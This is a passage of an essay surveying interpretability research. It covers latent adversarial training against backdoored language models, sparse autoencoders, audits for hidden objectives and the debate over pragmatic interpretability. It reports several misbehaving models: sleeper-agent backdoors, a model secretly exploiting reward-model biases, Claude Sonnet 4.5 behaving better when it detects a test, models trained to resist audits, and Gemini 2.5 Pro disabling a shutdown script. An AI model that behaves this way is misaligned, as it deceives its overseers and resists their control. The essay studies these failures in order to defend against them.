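Filan objected that almost any output is sometimes the right one, and that developers could block any output they never wanted. A model might have one neuron that triggers a drastic action for a bad reason and another that triggers the same action for an excellent reason. To train away only the unjustified behaviour, developers would have to know which neuron was which, and they would seem to need mechanistic interpretability to find out.

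Casper called this a good point. He replied that developers can't simply block something like lying, because it has no fixed list of forbidden words. He conceded that anyone who could reliably recognise bad outputs could in theory filter them all, but said this would often be too expensive, for example if a person had to check each one. Training the model to be robust would then be a useful addition to filters. His reply explains why the method could be worth having, but not how to separate justified from unjustified behaviour. The objection is strongest for actions that depend on context and weakest for those that are hardly ever acceptable, such as secretly inserting a security flaw into a customer's code.

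In EIS II, Casper wrote that mechanistic interpretability is not uniquely useful against deceptive alignment, and on the podcast he called it one of only two approaches that might work. The other is latent adversarial training, so both statements can be true. He thinks that people will have to work on the inside of the network to deal with such faults, but that they may not have to understand it. He was less consistent about how much mechanistic interpretability matters. He told Filan that in one sense "we really, really need it", but in EIS VIII he doubted that it would be necessary or sufficient. How much it is needed depends largely on how well latent adversarial training works.

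### Has latent adversarial training worked?

Latent adversarial training has done fairly well in tests on small models. Casper and colleagues planted Trojans in an image classifier, a text classifier and a language model, then trained each of them further on clean data. Latent adversarial training usually beat ordinary adversarial training. On a measure that combines normal accuracy with resistance to Trojans, it improved the image classifier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did when the triggers were pasted patches, but only 1.5% more when they were natural objects, which Casper considers closer to real faults. With the language model, it did better on one dataset and worse on another, with the same Trojans. Some settings strengthened the Trojans.

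A more targeted version did much better. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for disturbances that push a model towards a specific kind of bad behaviour. They used five language models with backdoors (Trojans) that made them give harmful answers. The training used general examples of harmful text but not the triggers. One model scored −12.9 for harmlessness when its trigger was present. Standard fine-tuning raised this only to −8.7, while adding the targeted method raised it to 2.7, slightly above the model's original score without the trigger.

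Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training by exploiting faults that nobody planted. On one model, the method matched or beat a strong baseline on all but one measure, with over 700 times less computation. The results also ease Filan's worry a little. Another model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so it had not simply learned to refuse anything suspicious.

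The method has clear limits, though. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the training was difficult to tune. The researchers could still get bomb-making advice of a sort with a friendly, handwritten question about the history of Molotov cocktails. In a separate test, they trained models to forget dangerous knowledge and then retrained them repeatedly on two examples. Models that had received latent adversarial training still recovered about 60% of the lost performance, compared with 75% for the others, so some of the knowledge evidently remained.

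Sheshadri and colleagues suggested they had found a solution to the "sleeper agent" problem, named after a 2024 experiment in which safety training failed to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes more cautiously that specialised training can reduce the risk under a defined threat model.

Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, have since removed a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Like the one in that experiment, the backdoor makes a model write insecure code. In their method, the early layers of the network learn to bring the bad behaviour back, and the middle layers learn to stop them. They criticise targeted latent adversarial training because it searches only within a fixed distance of the model's normal activations and so might miss some dangerous states. Their main comparisons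 don't include that method, so it is unclear whether theirs works better. Defenders using their method also have to anticipate the kind of harm an attacker wants, because they start by planting a toy backdoor that causes it. Steiner's point therefore still applies, since defenders can use these methods without knowing the trigger but still have to know roughly what bad behaviour to train against.

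### From tools to regulation

Casper also hopes that useful tools will lead to better regulation. In EIS XI, he suggests that researchers who find faults in real systems will show that auditing is possible and attract the attention of governments, which might then require audits before deployment. He compares these audits to the clinical trials that the US Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs. Audits would catch some harms directly, give developers a reason to avoid the rest, and delay deployment.

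On AXRP, he added that the faults need not be the ones that worry AI safety researchers most. Many more people care about whether AI systems are fair, for example. If a regulator required extensive fairness testing, AI systems would take longer and cost more to train and deploy, though this would not directly prevent a catastrophe. Governments could later adapt the same rules and tools to more dangerous failures. Casper thought this should appeal to anyone who wants to slow AI down for safety reasons, and he stressed that the near-term problems are worth solving anyway.

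The plan is most convincing where the near-term harm alone would justify the rule, because the delay is then a bonus for those who want it. A rule justified only by slowing AI down would be harder to defend to people who had supported it for fairness. It is also uncertain how well the tests would transfer, because an auditor checking for racial bias knows which groups to compare, but one looking for a hidden trigger may have no idea where to start. And a regulator could require audits that use only ordinary testing, which would be fine by Casper's own standard if ordinary testing found the faults more efficiently.

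## Have interpretability tools since met the engineering test?

In the two years after Casper's original posts, much of the field bet on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is an attempt at the missing step in the plan that Elhage and colleagues had sketched, which was to separate the features that overlap inside a network. An SAE is a small network that learns from the activations of a larger one. It rewrites each set of activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. In one common version, training minimises

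$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

where *x* is the original set of activations, *x̂* is the reconstruction, and the last term counts the features in the list *f(x)* that are not zero. The number *λ* sets the penalty for each active feature. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to label it. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and by turning it up made a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer.

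### Ten forecasts about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten forecasts about Anthropic's next SAE paper. It appeared later that month and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. He marked the results in *EIS XIII* (2024). The forecasts, which Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces in full, were roughly these:

| What the paper would do | Probability | Did it? |
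|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| Change the model's behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
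| Show that running a model through its SAE removes abilities the SAE never saw in training | 20% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs with an SAE | 15% | No |
| Do latent adversarial training on SAE features | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model, not just ones the features suggested | 5% | No |

Casper used the forecasts to score the paper. A forecast with probability *p* adds 1 − *p* to the score if it comes true and subtracts *p* if it doesn't. The total is therefore the number of forecasts that came true minus the sum of all the probabilities. Three came true and the probabilities add up to 3.74, so the paper scored −0.74. Casper concluded that it had underperformed his expectations.

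It had, but not by much. If the ten forecasts were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about one point in either direction. On Casper's own numbers, there was about a one in three chance that none of the seven unlikely things would happen. The score is weak evidence that this paper was unusually disappointing. What the seven misses have in common is more important, because most of them would have required Anthropic to show that SAEs could compete with other methods. (Casper said that two of them, the fine-tuning and the removal of unseen abilities, wouldn't really be interpretability anyway.)

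A question on the prediction market Manifold was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Sonnet. The answer was no, but the market's creator only presumed this after inviting objections.

### The charge of "safety washing"

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but said that Anthropic was still showing off hand-picked examples instead of beating baselines. He also accused the company of overselling its results and leaving out earlier work on misleading interpretations. He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", in which a company uses safety research to improve its image, explained the team's agenda better than practical safety did.

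Casper thought the publicity had helped mislead people about progress in interpretability. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament and the US president that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding AI models. Commenters replied that the firm was responsible for this falsehood, not Anthropic, since Olah and his colleagues had said clearly that much remained to be done. Casper called these points "basically fair" but still thought sweeping claims about interpretable features had encouraged the misconception.

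Another reader asked why turning features up and down didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that Anthropic had chosen its edits after seeing which features were available. He would have preferred a list of edits fixed in advance, and a comparison with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour. A third commenter defended Anthropic's decision to test first whether SAEs work on large models, arguing that outsiders could run many of the other experiments but not that one.

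That defence seems right, and it weakens the suspicion about motives, since a team that sincerely believed in the plan would also have wanted to know early whether it scaled. But Casper's complaint about the missing baselines doesn't depend on motives. One commenter also found that some of the published examples plainly about dangerous AI activated the "AI risk" feature only weakly, so an engineer using it as an alarm would have trouble choosing a threshold.

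### Five tiers of rigour

In EIS XIV, published in October 2024, Casper expanded his three kinds of evidence into five tiers:

1. **Pontification:** researchers look at some results and declare that they have interpreted the model.
2. **Basic science:** they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. **Streetlight or toy demonstrations:** they do a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or one chosen because the method was likely to work there.
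4. **Useful engineering:** they do a useful task better than other methods can, or do one that other methods can't.
5. **Net safety benefit:** the tool also reduces risk by more than it helps to make AI more capable.

Casper thought one study had barely reached the fourth tier. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, and taught them to expert players, whose chess improved. It was hard to see another way to do this. The study is also an example of "microscope AI", which Casper had come to doubt a few months earlier because of the transformer puzzle.

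Nothing had reached the fifth tier. Casper now wondered whether he should have worried less about mechanistic interpretability failing and more about what would happen if it succeeded. He expected it to favour defenders, since removing an ability from a model is probably easier than adding one. But he had little confidence that AI companies would use it only for safety, and a tool that mainly sped up AI development would break his rule about capabilities however well it worked. The fifth tier is a reasonable aim but a poor way to grade a single paper, because the grade would depend on what other people later do with the tool.

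A study that Casper placed high in the third tier shows how much a verdict can depend on the baseline. Researchers used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a small model that guesses people's occupations from short biographies. They had no examples that separated gender from occupation, which Casper thought made the task close to real debugging. Someone later found that deleting the gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Sam Marks, who led the original study, conceded that the task was easier than he had expected, but still thinks the method could work on harder problems where there are no telltale words to delete.

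EIS XIV also made eight new forecasts about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each required SAEs to compete with suitable baselines. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that what appears in "the next paper" depends on how a team divides its work into papers. He thought a good result on any of the eight would probably get its own paper, and the next paper might just as well report a failure. He recommended forecasting what would happen by a fixed date. Casper replied that his probabilities added up to 165%, so he expected only one or two successes, and promised not to complain much about a paper that did one thing really well. Shah's suggestion is better, because a fixed date would also have counted successes by anyone else.

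### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Shah's own team soon reported a failure. In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect requests for harmful information, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The usual method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the network. The team expected such a probe to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. They thought a probe restricted to a few SAE features might use only the relevant concepts and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

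The researchers used Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on these. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes with five or more features nearly matched the linear probe on familiar requests but fell further behind on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations helped, but not enough to close the gap with the linear probe.

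SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for punctuation. They fixed the data before making the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Bob did much the same in Casper's parable, except that the researchers used an SAE to find where to look. They thought they might have found the problem without one, given more time, because another group had made similar discoveries with simpler methods.

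Marks objected that the main test wasn't a fair trial of SAEs, because even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not produce a better classifier, particularly when there are plenty of labelled examples. He also pointed out that a linear probe used only to sort requests isn't interpretability in the relevant sense. He thought its success should therefore lower people's hopes for interpretability in general on such tasks, not just for SAEs. That is a fair defence of SAEs, but an engineer still has no reason to use one here.

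The team also relied on other groups' recent findings that SAEs lost to simpler methods at making models forget information and at steering their behaviour. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they win, and it moved most of its effort elsewhere. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) accepts the negative results but argues that they concern the wrong kind of task. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can collect examples and train a probe, while an SAE might find a concept that nobody had thought of. The question-mark feature and an experiment that Anthropic published the same spring both support this.

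### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it. The aim was to please reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned from made-up documents that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit 47 of these. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than only the behaviours it was trained on.

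Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Two teams had SAEs, quickly noticed features related to biases in reward models, and worked out the objective. A third team found the objective without SAEs by studying the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed to find it.

On 17 March 2025, four days after the audit appeared, Casper added EIS XV to the sequence. Its title refers to a new proof of concept for useful interpretability, which almost certainly means this audit. "Proof of concept" seems the right description. The teams didn't know what they were looking for, so the task was much closer to real debugging than most demonstrations are. But the researchers had planted the fault, as in Casper's own Trojan benchmark, and one team found it without SAEs. Marks later said that searching the training data by meaning had turned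 out to be a good baseline.

AuditBench (2026) is a larger test along the same lines. An AI agent with various tools investigates 56 language models, which have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. Tools that use a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which need only the model's inputs and outputs. Models that learned their behaviour from made-up documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. Training the models to resist detection made the audits harder still. The 2025 audit also involved made-up documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

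Two months after AuditBench, a newer interpretability tool had more success. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a system that describes a set of activations in ordinary prose, instead of an SAE's list of features, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Auditing agents that could read these descriptions beat the baselines. Casper had been asking for this kind of result, though the faults were still planted. Auditors also have to be careful, because a description good enough to rebuild the activations may still contain false statements.

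*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) describes the best example of a fault that nobody planted, which comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before release, the rate of bad behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs, which are much more complex, did no better here than steering.

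By Casper's standard, this is more impressive than winning an audit game, because it revealed a problem in a real product that the ordinary tests had missed. The obvious alternative is a more realistic set of tests, but these take time to write, and a better model may recognize them as tests too.

### Pragmatic or ambitious interpretability?

The Sonnet example opens an argument for what Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind call pragmatic interpretability. Nanda had once hoped researchers could reverse-engineer whole networks. By July 2025 he thought this vision was "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that month. Nanda had once seen a low chance that the field would be enormously important, but now saw a high chance that it would be moderately important.

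In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, his team recommends choosing a measurable task connected to a real safety problem, then trying the simplest methods first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they should stop after a couple of weeks and check whether they have learned anything that helps with such a task. The team names Casper among the people who made these points earlier and influenced its thinking.

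The team's best argument is its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 making them rebuild activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they needed to be or what the improvement was good for, and it learned far more from a few practical tests. Simple methods can also be enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. When the team told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied, and the team ended the investigation without looking inside the network.

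Leo Gao has defended the opposing view, ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand networks completely from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Nanda and Gao, identifies what seems the best argument for it. Networks build complicated computations out of simpler parts, so an efficient explanation has to describe how the parts fit together. Such an explanation would also directly address the difference between what a model outputs and how it produced that output. Steering and probing can work well on today's problems without addressing that difference, which matters because a deceptive model is dangerous when its outputs look fine.

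A commenter on the pragmatic post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for, and would have got nowhere by asking which projects would prove useful within ten years. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already do because they enjoy it most. Casper made a similar argument about balance to Filan in 2023.

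The pragmatists have the better case about how to measure progress, and their test doesn't rule out ambitious work. They say they would welcome a very complex method if it verifiably did better on an important task. It is harder to decide how long to wait for one. A commenter on *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* suggests that once a theory has a few applications, its elegance may be better evidence of its value than one more application. But the commenter thinks the theory probably needs some applications first, since plenty of elegant mathematics has no use.

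*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes combining the two approaches by training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, while forcing the assistant to pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can read. The accuracy of its predictions would measure progress, and to keep improving them the assistant would have to understand more of the model. People would not need to understand all of it themselves.

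Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, is also pragmatic but is guided more by curiosity. Nanda's team writes in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that the group starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries one method after another until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda's team considers the group unusually successful at exploring this way, but doubts that many other researchers could safely do so without a time limit.
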